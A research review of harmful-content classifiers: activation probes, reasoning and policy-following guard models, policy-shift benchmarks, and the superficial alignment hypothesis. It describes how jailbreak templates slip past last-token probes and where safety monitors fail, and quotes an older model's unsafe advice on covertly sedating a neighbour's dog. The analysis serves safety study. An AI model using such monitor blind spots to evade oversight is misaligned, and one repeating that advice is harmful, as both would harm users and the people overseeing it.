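In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and several kinds of harmless text. To test a probe on one dataset, Fomin trained it on all the others. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets and 0.912 when the test dataset was new. For three other models, the AUROC on new datasets ranged from 0.829 to 0.920.

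The table compares the results for Llama 3.1 8B with those of Wang and colleagues' two narrowly trained probes for the same model.

| Unseen dataset | Narrow training: accuracy (%) | Broad training: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly (harmless) | 86.0 and 94.2 | 99.6 |
| AdvBench (harmful) | 41.7 and 15.2 | 90.8 |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 29.0 and 7.5 | 42.8 |

Broad training removed most of the failure on AdvBench, which supports the idea that a mismatch between questions and commands caused much of it. The mismatch can't explain why HarmBench remained so hard, since its requests are commands too. The two HarmBench figures are not quite comparable, because Fomin used 400 requests, twice as many as in HarmBench's standard set, and the additional ones may be less obviously harmful.

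The choice of threshold also matters. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) again tested Llama 3.1 8B on datasets left out of training, and found an AUROC of about 0.81 for HarmBench against a shared pool of harmless prompts. A probe can thus rank most harmful requests above most harmless ones and still miss more than half of the harmful ones at the default threshold, because scores may all be lower on a new dataset.

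Even with 18 datasets, a classifier trained on the raw activations could identify which dataset a prompt came from 89% of the time. Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising one of those reveals the label. Fomin does not claim that such shortcuts cause the whole drop. Removing 14 features identified as shortcuts changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points out of 100, apparently because other features replaced them.

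Llorente-Saguer's results suggest that probes can generalize from a small training set if it lacks obvious surface cues. Llorente-Saguer removed final punctuation and fitted probes for 12 small models on 100 harmful AdvBench prompts and 100 harmless Alpaca prompts. On harmful requests from HarmBench and JailbreakBench, which the probes had not seen, the average AUROC was 0.96 against harmless Alpaca prompts and about 0.98 against harmless XSTest questions. The XSTest result is more impressive because a keyword counter should confuse those questions with harmful requests. But the harmful requests were mostly commands, not questions, so these were not minimal pairs, and sentence form might have helped the probes.

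Unlike those of Wang and colleagues, these probes also used the highest value of each activation anywhere in the prompt, instead of the last token's value, and a layer chosen on separate validation data, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the cleaner data. The probes ranked prompts well but were less useful than a strong guard model. At a 1% false positive rate, their average recall was 80%, against 99.6% for WildGuard on the same test.

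High benchmark scores for probes need the same caution as those for guard models. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) used WildGuardMix to train a probe that tracks how a prompt's harm score changes from layer to layer. Its F1 score averaged 84.7 to 89.3 across eight tests, depending on the language model, and was 90.8 to 95.8 on XSTest. Yet a simple classifier on the embedding layer, where a token's numbers don't yet depend on its neighbours, averaged 79.0 to 84.7 and scored 87.9 to 91.8 on XSTest. The later layers added four to seven points to the average, so most of the score was available from something close to a list of the prompt's words.

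### What a probe misses and the model still encodes

A probe's failure shows what the probe learned, which can differ greatly from what the model encodes. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the same models directly whether prompts were safe, the models classified 96.5 to 100% correctly on every dataset. Gemma 3 4B recognised 98.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, while the probes on its activations had caught 7.5% and 29.5%. The models might also have used surface cues, but nobody had trained them on these datasets' labels, so they had less opportunity to learn accidental links, such as one between question marks and harm. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes were at fault and not the models' comprehension, a more limited claim than their title might suggest.

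One reason for the gap is where a probe takes its activations from. Doda's last-token probes caught about 95% of plain harmful requests but only 64 to 87% of the same requests wrapped in jailbreak templates. In every missed prompt where Doda could locate the original request, the same probe scored at least one token of that request as harmful, but the score had fallen by the last token.

This doesn't show that the probe had detected harm, because it also gave a high score to at least one token in every harmless XSTest question. Doda therefore fitted a simple statistical model to the full sequence of activations, using only plain prompts. This model recovered 90 to 95% of the missed jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 6 to 15% of the XSTest questions, fewer than the last-token probe had. Evidently, earlier parts of the prompt contained information that the last-token probe missed. Some of that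 information may have concerned the jailbreak templates themselves, though, since the XSTest questions didn't use them. Harmless requests in the same templates would have been a better control.

A probe's performance also depends on what the model is doing when its activations are taken. David and Fomin appended a short instruction telling the model to classify the message, and took the activations at the end of that instruction. This raised the AUROC by up to four points when averaged over unseen datasets, and from about 81 to 91 out of 100 for HarmBench on Llama. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign". Asking for a classification seems to make differences between inputs easier for a linear probe to use. David and Fomin do not claim that the result measures true harmfulness.

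A probe's training target also determines what it detects. In an example from Li, Yang and colleagues, a user asks Llama for a graphic depiction of domestic violence and the model refuses. A probe trained to recognise harmful requests scores the prompt 0.998, while one trained to predict unsafe answers scores it 0.069. Both scores are correct, because the request is harmful and the refusal is safe. Models appear to encode harmfulness and refusal partly separately, so a probe trained on one can be a poor measure of the other.

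A probe that accurately detects harmful prompts has not necessarily found the model's own concept of harm. Llorente-Saguer fitted two kinds of probe to the same layer of the same models, one using the last token and the other using the highest activations across the prompt. Both separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, but their weights pointed in directions about 73 degrees apart, and removing the last-token probe's direction from the activations barely affected a probe of the other kind. At least one of these probes, and possibly both, must therefore be using something other than what the model uses to recognise harm.

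## Classifiers that reason or apply a written policy

Several newer classifiers use the rule they are supposed to enforce more directly. Some write out reasoning before they give a verdict, some receive the policy as text with each request, and some train on examples that developers generate from a list of rules. The best argument that these classifiers judge substance is that a list of alarming words can't be used to apply a rule its makers never saw. If a classifier's verdicts change to match a new policy, it must be using what the policy says.

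### Reasoning, run-time policies and generated data

Liu and colleagues first trained GuardReasoner to imitate GPT-4o's written reasoning. They then had it judge each training example several times, selected the examples on which it gave both correct and incorrect verdicts, and trained it to prefer the outputs with correct verdicts. The finished 8-billion-parameter model writes about 260 tokens per query, compared with 17 for a guard that outputs only labels. Its F1 score for detecting harmful requests, harmful answers and refusals averaged 84.1, two points above WildGuard's.

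OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, also reasons, but the developer supplies the policy. The model reads the policy together with the text and decides whether the text breaks it, so developers can change the rules by editing the policy instead of retraining the model. As a judge in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, it barely reacted to added refusals and disclaimers. DynaGuard (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) works similarly but makes the reasoning optional. Shieldstral, a recent guard with 3 billion parameters, gives scores instead. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) applied Shieldstral to the rules of the social network Bluesky. The model read the full policy ten times per post, once for each type of harm, and the highest score above 0.5 decided the label.

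*SingGuard* warns that a guard can be given a new policy in its prompt and still judge content as it did before. The paper therefore relabels the same content under edited policies, so that some labels change and others don't. Roblox, the games company, trained its guard on more than 384,000 varied policy instructions, according to *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025).

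Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers use written rules to generate training data. The rules, called a "constitution", describe prohibited content, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon, and permitted content, such as ordinary chemistry homework. Developers use a language model to generate requests and answers of both kinds, then translate and restyle them and train the classifiers on the results. This lets developers give harmful and harmless examples the same range of styles, which weakens the link between style and label. But the model that generates the examples can add cues of its own, as GPT-4 did in WildGuardMix.

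These classifiers raise few false alarms on ordinary traffic. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the 2025 version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, within the margin of error. The 2026 version flagged 0.05% of live traffic in its trial. The two figures aren't directly comparable, and neither is strong evidence about hard cases, because very little ordinary traffic involves topics related to weapons. If one harmless exchange in 1,000 discussed dangerous chemistry or biology, a classifier could wrongly flag half of those and nothing else, and its flag rate would still be 0.05%.

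### Changing the rule while the input stays fixed

A policy test gives the classifier the same input under two policies, one that forbids it and one that allows it, whereas a minimal pair changes the text and keeps the rule fixed. Because the input is identical both times, its surface cues cannot explain a change of verdict, and a classifier that responds only to the input must get one of the two wrong.

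Failing this test doesn't prove that a classifier relies on surface cues, because a classifier with an excellent but fixed concept of harm would also fail. The test is most informative when a classifier passes, but even then the classifier might be reacting to the policy's tone rather than its content.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest test of this kind, an image benchmark called PolicyShiftBench. Each of its 2,000 items combines one of 265 images with seven active policies, one for each type of risk, such as nudity, violence or privacy. The policies come in 28 variants. For example, a medical nudity policy allows exposed bodies in medical or educational contexts, while a strict family policy blocks them everywhere. To label the items, three vision models voted on factual attributes of each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon, and a program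 applied each policy's rule to those attributes.

The main measure is the Policy Shift Score,

$$\mathrm{PSS} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\frac{1}{|F_g|}\sum_{(i,j)\in F_g} c_i\,c_j$$

Each group $g$ contains the items that share an image and a type of risk, and $F_g$ is the set of pairs in that group whose correct verdicts differ. The value $c_i$ is 1 if the model judged item $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise. A model gets credit for a pair only if it judges both items correctly. A model that ignores the policy scores 0, and one that flips a coin for every item would score about 25%.

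| Model | Accuracy (%) | Policy Shift Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 7B (for images) | 51.6 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 60.2 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3.5 35B, with reasoning | 67.2 | 29.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 52.6 | 4.8 |
| PolicyShiftGuard 7B | 78.1 | 72.1 |

All six specialised guards in the study scored below 11%, much worse than coin flips, so they mostly gave an image the same verdict whatever the policy. Song and colleagues conclude that such guards can often spot risky content but don't revise their verdict when the rules change. It is doubtful from these data that the guards can often spot risky content, because their accuracy was close to 50% and their best F1 score, 59, is lower than the 67 or so that a guard would get by blocking everything.

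GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash clearly use the policy, but training helps even more. PolicyShiftGuard is Qwen2.5-VL 7B trained on pairs of prompts about the same image, one with a policy that blocks it and one with a policy that allows it. Training also penalized the model whenever its "unsafe" score under the blocking policy didn't exceed its score under the allowing policy by a set margin. The average F1 score was 76.9 with this penalty and 59.2 without it.

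Because this training targets almost exactly what the benchmark measures, the results on unfamiliar policies matter most. On 12 policy variants not used in training, PolicyShiftGuard still had a Policy Shift Score of 70.4%, but its accuracy fell from 86% to 70%, below Gemini 3 Flash's 78%. On a separate five-policy image test from *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), it scored 61.7, compared with 48.7 for the original Qwen model. PolicyShiftGuard therefore learned more than the particular rules it was trained on, though the skill transfers imperfectly.

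Some of the errors probably occur because the model misperceives the image. For example, a model that overlooks a licence plate will misapply a privacy rule it has read correctly. People got 89% of the items right, so a few labels may also be wrong or debatable.

### Removing or softening a rule in text

The closest equivalent for text is an experiment by Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*. They took texts that broke a supplied policy and deleted from the policy only the rules that each text broke, which changed the correct verdict from "unsafe" to "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, gave the new correct verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard 8B, the only model in the comparison built for this task, did so in 36%.

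When the researchers deleted the whole policy, all three models classified nearly everything as safe. DynaGuard therefore needs a policy to flag a text, but apparently the policy often needn't contain the rule the text breaks. Changing the order of the rules also lowered its accuracy from 82% to 74%, although the order doesn't affect what the policy means.

The comparison probably makes Qwen3-4B look better than it is. Its F1 score under the full policy was only 27, so it missed most violations and would often have answered "safe" after the deletion even if it had ignored the change. This is less of a problem for the reasoning version, whose F1 score of 55 was close to DynaGuard's 57. In some cases another rule on the list may also have covered the text, which would make DynaGuard's verdict defensible.

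LLM judges do better on a gentler version of the test. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had five judges assess records of AI agents' actions under a strict policy and a lenient one that covered the same risks. For example, the lenient policy replaced "must not" with "should avoid". The judges changed between 32% and 71% of their verdicts. Of the 516 changes, 515 went from "unsafe" to "safe", as expected under a more lenient policy.

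As a control, the researchers reworded the policy without changing its meaning, which three annotators confirmed. On average, this changed at most 7.6% of a judge's verdicts beyond the share that changed when the same input was repeated. The most disruptive rewording, which only moved the exceptions to the front, changed 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts. Rewording had no measurable effect on GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest judge tested. In Weng and colleagues' own figures, every judge reacted several times more strongly to the real policy change than to the rewording, which contradicts their conclusion that judges respond to real and cosmetic changes "with comparable strength".

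However, a softer tone alone might produce this result. A judge that flags less whenever a policy sounds relaxed would change its verdicts in the right direction without working out which rule applies to which action. Some evidence suggests that this happens. Human labels under strict and lenient standards differed for half of the records in the pool that supplied the cases. If the tested cases kept that mix, three of the five judges changed too many verdicts, and DeepSeek-V3.2 changed 71%. The deletion test is harder because the tone of the policy hardly changes.

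Policy tests also need reliable labels. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) found identical inputs with opposite labels in PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark for judging whether a web agent's actions broke a given policy. In one pair, the policy and all 18 listed actions were the same, so no classifier could have got both items right.

### Whether reasoning improves verdicts

Reasoning helped Qwen models on both the image test and the deletion test. It also helped in *AdaGuard* (2026), which trained a guard to choose which rules to reason about and compared its verdicts with and without the reasoning. At nearly every stage of training, reasoning corrected more verdicts than it made wrong, and by the end it corrected about 23% of verdicts.

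The benefit of reasoning is much less clear on ordinary safety tests, where the policy doesn't change. Liu and colleagues reported a large gain for a 1-billion-parameter model, which had an average F1 score of 81.0 when trained with reasoning and 74.7 when trained on the same texts with only the labels. But the 8-billion-parameter label-only model scored just 67.5, well below the smaller one, which suggests that something went wrong in training.

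Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, repeated the comparison on GuardReasoner's training data, with three runs of each kind. The same 1-billion-parameter model scored 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. The published GuardReasoner of that size, which had more training, scored 82.05. A much smaller network that only outputs labels scored 82.9 using about a hundredth of the computation.

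The reasoning guard also did worse when false alarms had to be rare. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 10% of harmful texts, while the small network caught 45%. Na attributes this to the reasoning guard's scores, which cluster near 0 and 1 and leave little room to adjust the threshold.

Equal F1 scores don't show that the two guards use the same evidence. Na raises the possibility that the standard tests may be too easy for reasoning to improve scores. Na expects reasoning to help when a policy takes several steps to apply, which would fit the results with supplied policies. But training a guard to reason can lower its scores even when the policy is supplied. Song and colleagues found that versions of PolicyShiftGuard that reasoned had F1 scores 4 to 12 points lower than versions that answered at once.

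### Whether the reasons produce the verdict

A guard might reach its verdict when it reads the text and then write reasons to match. The usual training data would encourage this. For example, GPT-4o had the correct label when it wrote GuardReasoner's training examples, so they show how to justify a known answer. According to *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, developers of reasoning guards generally haven't tested whether the explanations are faithful, meaning they reflect the actual basis of the decision.

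Na offers two pieces of evidence that the guard reaches its verdict before it writes its reasons. When the guard wrote new reasoning for the same input several times, the majority verdict differed from the original for only 5% of inputs. Na also trained a probe on the guard's activations at the verdict and applied it to earlier points in the reasoning. The probe's average confidence that the text was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the end.

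Both results fit the claim, but neither is strong evidence for it. A guard that depended on its reasoning would also give stable verdicts, because sound reasoning should reach the same conclusion each time. Average confidence can stay flat while confidence rises in some cases and falls in others. A more direct test would replace the reasoning with an argument for the other verdict and check whether the guard follows it. The results in *AdaGuard* count against the claim as a general rule, because reasons that only followed from a verdict could not have corrected it.

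Guards sometimes give reasons that contradict their verdicts. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes guards that identify a danger in their reasoning and then answer "safe", and guards that find nothing wrong and answer "unsafe". The researchers trained a guard to avoid these mismatches and used an automatic evaluator to score whether its reasons applied the policy correctly and supported its verdict. Two partial versions of their method scored almost the same for consistency, 9.13 and 9.11, but their F1 scores on harmful requests were 75.9 and 81.1. Evidently, a guard's reasons can be about as coherent when its verdict is wrong as when it is right.

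Coherent reasons can also sway people. Liu and colleagues took cases where GuardReasoner disagreed with a benchmark's label, showed three annotators the model's verdict and explanation, and asked them to relabel the cases. With the revised labels, the largest GuardReasoner's F1 score on harmful requests rose from 81 to 90, while Llama Guard 3's rose by less than a point. Some of the original labels were surely wrong, but the annotators had just read a fluent argument for GuardReasoner's answer, so their judgments were not independent of it.

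### A guard trained to mark the harmful words

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, February 2026) presents LEG, a single network with at most 304 million parameters that classifies a request and, as an explanation, marks the words that make it unsafe. To create training labels for the words, the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini two leading questions about each request, why it was safe and why it was unsafe. They kept only the words that appeared in both answers, and only if the model had rejected the false premise.

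The scores of LEG's other versions suggest that its F1 score of 92.9 on XSTest is due mostly to its training data. The score is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that learning to explain helps a guard judge meaning.

| Training data | F1, labels only | F1, with explanations | False alarms with explanations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 88.1 | 92.9 | 1.6 |
| Aegis2 | 75.4 | 78.0 | 22.0 |
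| ToxicChat | 69.1 | 77.1 | 11.2 |

These figures are for the largest version. Training on explanations added three to eight points, while the choice of dataset changed the score by about 15. The best dataset also contains harmless lookalikes modelled on XSTest. In a smaller version trained on WildGuardMix, explanations lowered the score from 87.1 to 85.6.

Another experiment gives better evidence that LEG learned more than a vocabulary. The researchers removed every training example on four topics and then tested the guard on them. Its F1 scores on violence, fraud and disinformation barely changed, but its score on copyright fell from 87 to 62. The guard can therefore classify examples on some topics without having seen their typical words labeled "unsafe". It may still have used the command form, which is associated with harm across topics in WildGuardMix.

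LEG is also one of the few guards whose explanations have been tested for faithfulness. The researchers hid the words it had marked most confidently and ran the classifier again. For the largest version trained on WildGuardMix, hiding three words lowered the F1 score from 88 to 78 on WildGuardMix's own test set and from 82 to 47 on Aegis2's. The classifier evidently depends on the words it marks, but a comparison with hiding other words would have made the result more convincing.

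A guard can pass this faithfulness test while relying on a shortcut. A keyword list would pass perfectly, because deleting its keywords always removes its basis for flagging a text. LEG's training may encourage keyword use, since it adds a penalty for errors on words that mostly appear with the same label across the dataset. The marked words can show a developer what the guard relied on, but minimal pairs are still needed to test whether it interprets those words correctly in context.

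## The superficial alignment hypothesis and its first evidence

Guard models learn from labelled texts, whereas an aligned model learns to refuse harmful requests during its training as an assistant. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis (SAH), that training adds little, so an aligned model gains almost all its knowledge of harm in pretraining.

The first evidence came from experiments in 2023 and 2024 on models that are now several generations old, so it is a poor guide to current models. But these experiments started the debate over the hypothesis, and later work such as *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) still cites their best-known finding, that post-training mostly changes the first tokens of an answer and its stylistic tokens.

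### The hypothesis and its corollary

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) originally defined the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model gains its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model might continue a question as a forum thread, an exam paper or a list of further questions. On this view, alignment teaches it to use the format of a helpful reply.

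Zhou and colleagues reason that if alignment is largely a matter of learning style, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant. This corollary is much easier to test than the hypothesis, and LIMA tests it directly.

However, the corollary could be true even if the hypothesis is false, because a few examples might teach a model something new, such as a simple code. The reverse is possible too, since some formats might take many examples to learn. The corollary also doesn't specify how good the resulting assistant has to be. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" lack precise definitions, which makes it hard to tell what would count as evidence against the SAH.

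### Training on 1,000 examples

To make LIMA, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted the last 50 from an existing dataset. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers shared the tone of a helpful assistant. They used no preference training or reinforcement learning.

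Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of five other systems.

| Compared with | LIMA better (%) | Neither significantly better (%) | Other system better (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53 | 21 | 26 |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | 44 | 21 | 35 |
| Bard (Google) | 33 | 25 | 42 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 24 | 22 | 54 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 18 | 25 | 57 |

People usually quote the result that LIMA's answers were equal to or preferred over GPT-4's in 43% of cases. That figure includes ties, and LIMA won 24% of the comparisons outright.

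The comparison with Alpaca 65B is better evidence for the corollary because Alpaca uses the same base model, fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. The commercial systems differed in both base model and post-training, so comparisons with them can't separate the two effects.

Smaller experiments supported the same conclusion. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on between 2,000 and 32,000 Stack Exchange answers, using more examples did not improve ChatGPT's grades for the model's helpfulness. Filtering the training answers for quality and style raised the average grade from 3.33 to 3.83 out of 6. But adding 30,000 similar forum answers is a weak test of what other kinds of training could add, such as practice on mathematics problems with checked solutions.

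LIMA's training examples also contained no conversations longer than one question and one answer. In live chats, it failed on 15 of 42 turns. Adding 30 longer conversations to the training set reduced this to 1 of 46. Zhou and colleagues argue that the ability to hold longer conversations must already have been in the base model, which seems plausible because 30 conversations could hardly teach a model how people refer back to earlier remarks.

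### LIMA's safety test

The 1,000 examples included 13 prompts that were toxic or malicious to some degree. Zhou and colleagues wrote answers that declined all or part of each request and explained why. They then checked LIMA's answers to 30 sensitive prompts from the test set and judged 24 (80%) safe. Ten of the 30 prompts were malicious, and LIMA answered six of those safely.

LIMA refused, for instance, to give out a celebrity's address. It was more likely to give an unsafe answer when the malicious intent was implicit. In the paper's example, a user complained about a neighbour's barking dog and asked what to slip into its food to make it sleep, preferably something that would look natural. LIMA recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it.

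The request contains hardly any alarming words, so a reader has to infer that the user plans to secretly drug someone else's animal. A model that refuses based on surface cues would tend to miss such a request and catch more explicit ones.

Other explanations fit equally well, though. LIMA may have recognised the plan but not learned from 13 examples that it should refuse to help. Implicit intent is also harder to recognise, so even a model with a good concept of harm would probably make more mistakes on it.

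The test is too small to decide between these explanations. Six safe answers out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, and the pattern for implicit intent is based on at most four unsafe answers. Zhou and colleagues report no results for a version trained without the 13 safety examples, so the effect of those examples is unknown. A better test would use minimal pairs of prompts that describe the same plan, once openly and once by implication.

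### Comparing an aligned model with its base model

LIMA shows that a little training can have a large effect on answers, but not what the training changes. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked at this more directly by comparing aligned models with their own base models, one token at a time. The method has three steps:

1. Give the aligned model a question $q$ and record its answer $o_1, o_2, \ldots$, choosing the most probable token each time.
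2. At each position $t$, give the base model the question and the aligned model's answer up to that point.
3. Rank every possible next token by the probability the base model assigns to it, and find the rank of the token that the aligned model chose:

$$\eta_t = \text{rank of } o_t \text{ under } P_{\text{base}}(\,\cdot \mid q, o_1, \ldots, o_{t-1})$$

A position is unshifted if $\eta_t = 1$, meaning both models rank the same token first. It is marginal if $\eta_t$ is 2 or 3, and shifted if $\eta_t$ is 4 or more.

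Across 1,000 questions, 77.7% of the tokens Llama-2-7b-chat chose were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal, and 7.8% were shifted. Lin and colleagues reported that about 5 to 8% of tokens were shifted across the three pairs of models they compared.

The shifted tokens were mostly discourse markers, such as "However" and "Remember", and parts of refusals and safety disclaimers, such as "cannot" and "sorry". Tokens that carried facts were mostly unshifted. In one answer about a dog breed, once the base model had received the aligned model's polite opening, its top choices included "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight and length. The differences between the two models shrank as an answer went on.

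These results fit the SAH well, but the percentages overstate how similar the two models are. At each position, the base model sees everything the aligned model has already written. When it predicts the tenth word of a refusal, it has the first nine, and almost any language model could continue from there. Many tokens are also easy to predict from grammar or from the first half of a word. Comparing two unrelated models in the same way would show how much agreement to expect from these two effects alone.

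A small percentage of shifted tokens can also add up to many in a single answer. Llama-2-7b-chat's answers averaged 247 words, so a typical one would have contained at least 19 shifted tokens.

For safety, the main objection is that a count treats every token as equally important. One rare token can change the meaning of a whole answer, as "cannot" does after "I". In the massacre example from *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, setting the first word of the reply stopped the base model from refusing. Training that changes only a few early tokens could therefore decide whether a user gets a refusal or instructions.

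A defender of the SAH can accept this, because the hypothesis concerns where a model's knowledge comes from, not how much a change matters to users. If the base model can continue both the refusal and the instructions, it already has the knowledge required for either answer.

That reply doesn't explain what triggers a refusal. The token count also doesn't show whether the trigger is the request's meaning or its wording, or at which stage of training the model learned it. Later researchers have measured how far the two models' predictions diverge on harmful requests specifically.

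### Turning a base model into an assistant with a prompt

If post-training mostly selects a format, a prompt might do the same. Lin and colleagues tested this without changing the base model's weights, using URIAL, a fixed text of about 1,000 tokens that goes before the user's question. It starts with instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless, which also allow the model to reject some requests. Three sample questions follow, with answers in the style of ChatGPT. One of the questions is how best to torture a friend who stole some money, and its answer contains an apology, a refusal and a suggestion to talk to someone.

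The researchers had GPT-4 grade the answers to 800 ordinary prompts and ChatGPT grade the safety of the answers to 200 harmful ones. The table gives the average grades out of 5, with helpfulness first and safety second.

| Base model | Plain question template | URIAL | Official fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.05 / 1.57 | 4.22 / 4.29 | 4.10 / 5.00 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.70 / 1.50 | 4.72 / 4.96 | 4.50 / 5.00 |
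| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.57 / 4.92 | 4.36 / 4.75 |

With URIAL, all three base models scored higher for helpfulness than their fine-tuned versions. The smaller Llama model scored clearly lower for safety than its fine-tuned version, but using eight sample questions instead of three raised its safety score to 4.97.

A shorter version of URIAL is more informative about cue reliance. It kept only one sample question, a harmless one about renewable energy, and still raised the safety grade of Llama 2 70B from 1.50 to 4.88. The prompt had no example of a harmful request being refused, so the model could not have copied a link between certain words and refusal. It presumably used something from pretraining to decide which requests to reject.

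A model might have done well on the 200 safety prompts just by reacting to alarming words, because the prompts came from collections of harmful requests and included no harmless requests that looked similar. The grades may also be too generous to answers that contain apologies, since Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that later judge models from OpenAI strongly preferred them.

Post-training may even have made one of the models more reliant on surface cues. The fine-tuned version of Llama 2 70B refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, which Lin and colleagues contrast with URIAL's more flexible behaviour. This is only one case, but it is the kind of mistake a model makes when it reacts to the word "murder".

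URIAL did less well in a broader test reported in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024). The test used MT-Bench, in which a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades both answers out of 10. In all nine comparisons, the fine-tuned model had a higher average score than the base model with URIAL. The gap was tiny for Llama 2 70B (7.20 against 7.11) but large for GPT-4 (8.99 against 6.50).

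Much of GPT-4's gap came from the follow-up questions, which URIAL has no examples of. Adding examples of follow-ups to the prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's grade on these questions from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the fine-tuned version's 7.73. So part of the shortfall came from the missing format, as the SAH would predict.

Zhao and colleagues also found that URIAL owed some of its success to its text-generation settings, which always pick the most probable token and penalise repetition. With these settings, a base version of Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on first questions without any prompt, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The prompt therefore contributed less than it seemed to, but this arguably supports the SAH, because the base model could already follow many instructions without it.

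The style of the sample answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers replaced each answer with one from a different question of the same type, the Mistral model's grade fell from 6.99 to 6.24. When they used answers from other types of question, which made the style wrong too, it fell to 4.13.

### Imitating a particular aligned model

A prompted base model could earn high grades without writing the same things as an aligned one. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, tested for this difference by prompting base versions of Llama 2 and Mistral to imitate their aligned versions' answers. They reasoned that if a prompt can consistently bring out an ability, the model already has it.

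They reduced each answer to its set of word stems and measured the overlap between two answers $A$ and $B$ as

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is 1 if the answers use exactly the same stems and 0 if they share none. Even two answers by the same aligned model to the same question overlap only partly, so the researchers used that overlap as the target. On open-ended questions from LIMA's data, the best prompts gave the base version of Llama 2 an overlap of 0.33 with the aligned version, against a target of 0.34. On questions about disputed topics, the figures were 0.31 and 0.36.

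Those prompts included the aligned model's answers to similar questions and a summary of the answer that the base model was supposed to imitate, so some of the matching content may have come from the summary. The comparison also seems to favour the base model, because its overlap is the best of five attempts, while the target is an average over pairs of answers.

In the same study, the aligned Llama model's answers were several times longer than the base model's, and a single aligned answer often combined points that the base model made only across several attempts. Base answers that contained information the aligned model left out were usually poor. On disputed questions, the aligned model was much more likely to present both sides. Selecting and combining material this way is more than adding a polite opening, but it doesn't require new knowledge.

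Lake and colleagues tested only models of up to 7 billion parameters, on English questions that mostly invite opinion or advice. They did not test reasoning, or whether a base model can match an aligned model's choice of which requests to refuse. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) similarly criticizes LIMA and URIAL for showing that superficial methods work to some extent without measuring how much of alignment is superficial.

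### Missing benchmarks and the appeal of style

LIMA attracted criticism almost at once. The 2023 blog post *MetaAI*, named after the company that made the model, criticizes Zhou and colleagues for running no standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning or truthfulness, and for counting ties as successes. It also points out that they wrote most of the test prompts themselves and did not try the 30 sensitive ones on any rival system. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether giving safe answers 80% of the time was good for 2023.

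Some commenters thought this too harsh. One replied that people's judgements are generally more informative than benchmarks, which often contain faulty questions or leak into training data, and that competing with GPT-4 at all was impressive. Another pointed out that tests such as MMLU, a large set of exam questions, measure capabilities that the alignment training of the time didn't improve. This is a good defence of the SAH, which predicts that fine-tuning will leave such scores roughly unchanged.

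The post also argues that a small set of examples can't guarantee that a model will never produce harmful output, since the examples are equally consistent with a character who behaves well until some trigger appears. A commenter replied that the SAH doesn't claim that harmful answers will be eliminated. The disagreement depends on what it means to tune a model "sufficiently", which the corollary doesn't define.

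The evidence was stronger for the doubts about preference votes. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned base models on large numbers of ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Yet on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the models did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes did worse.

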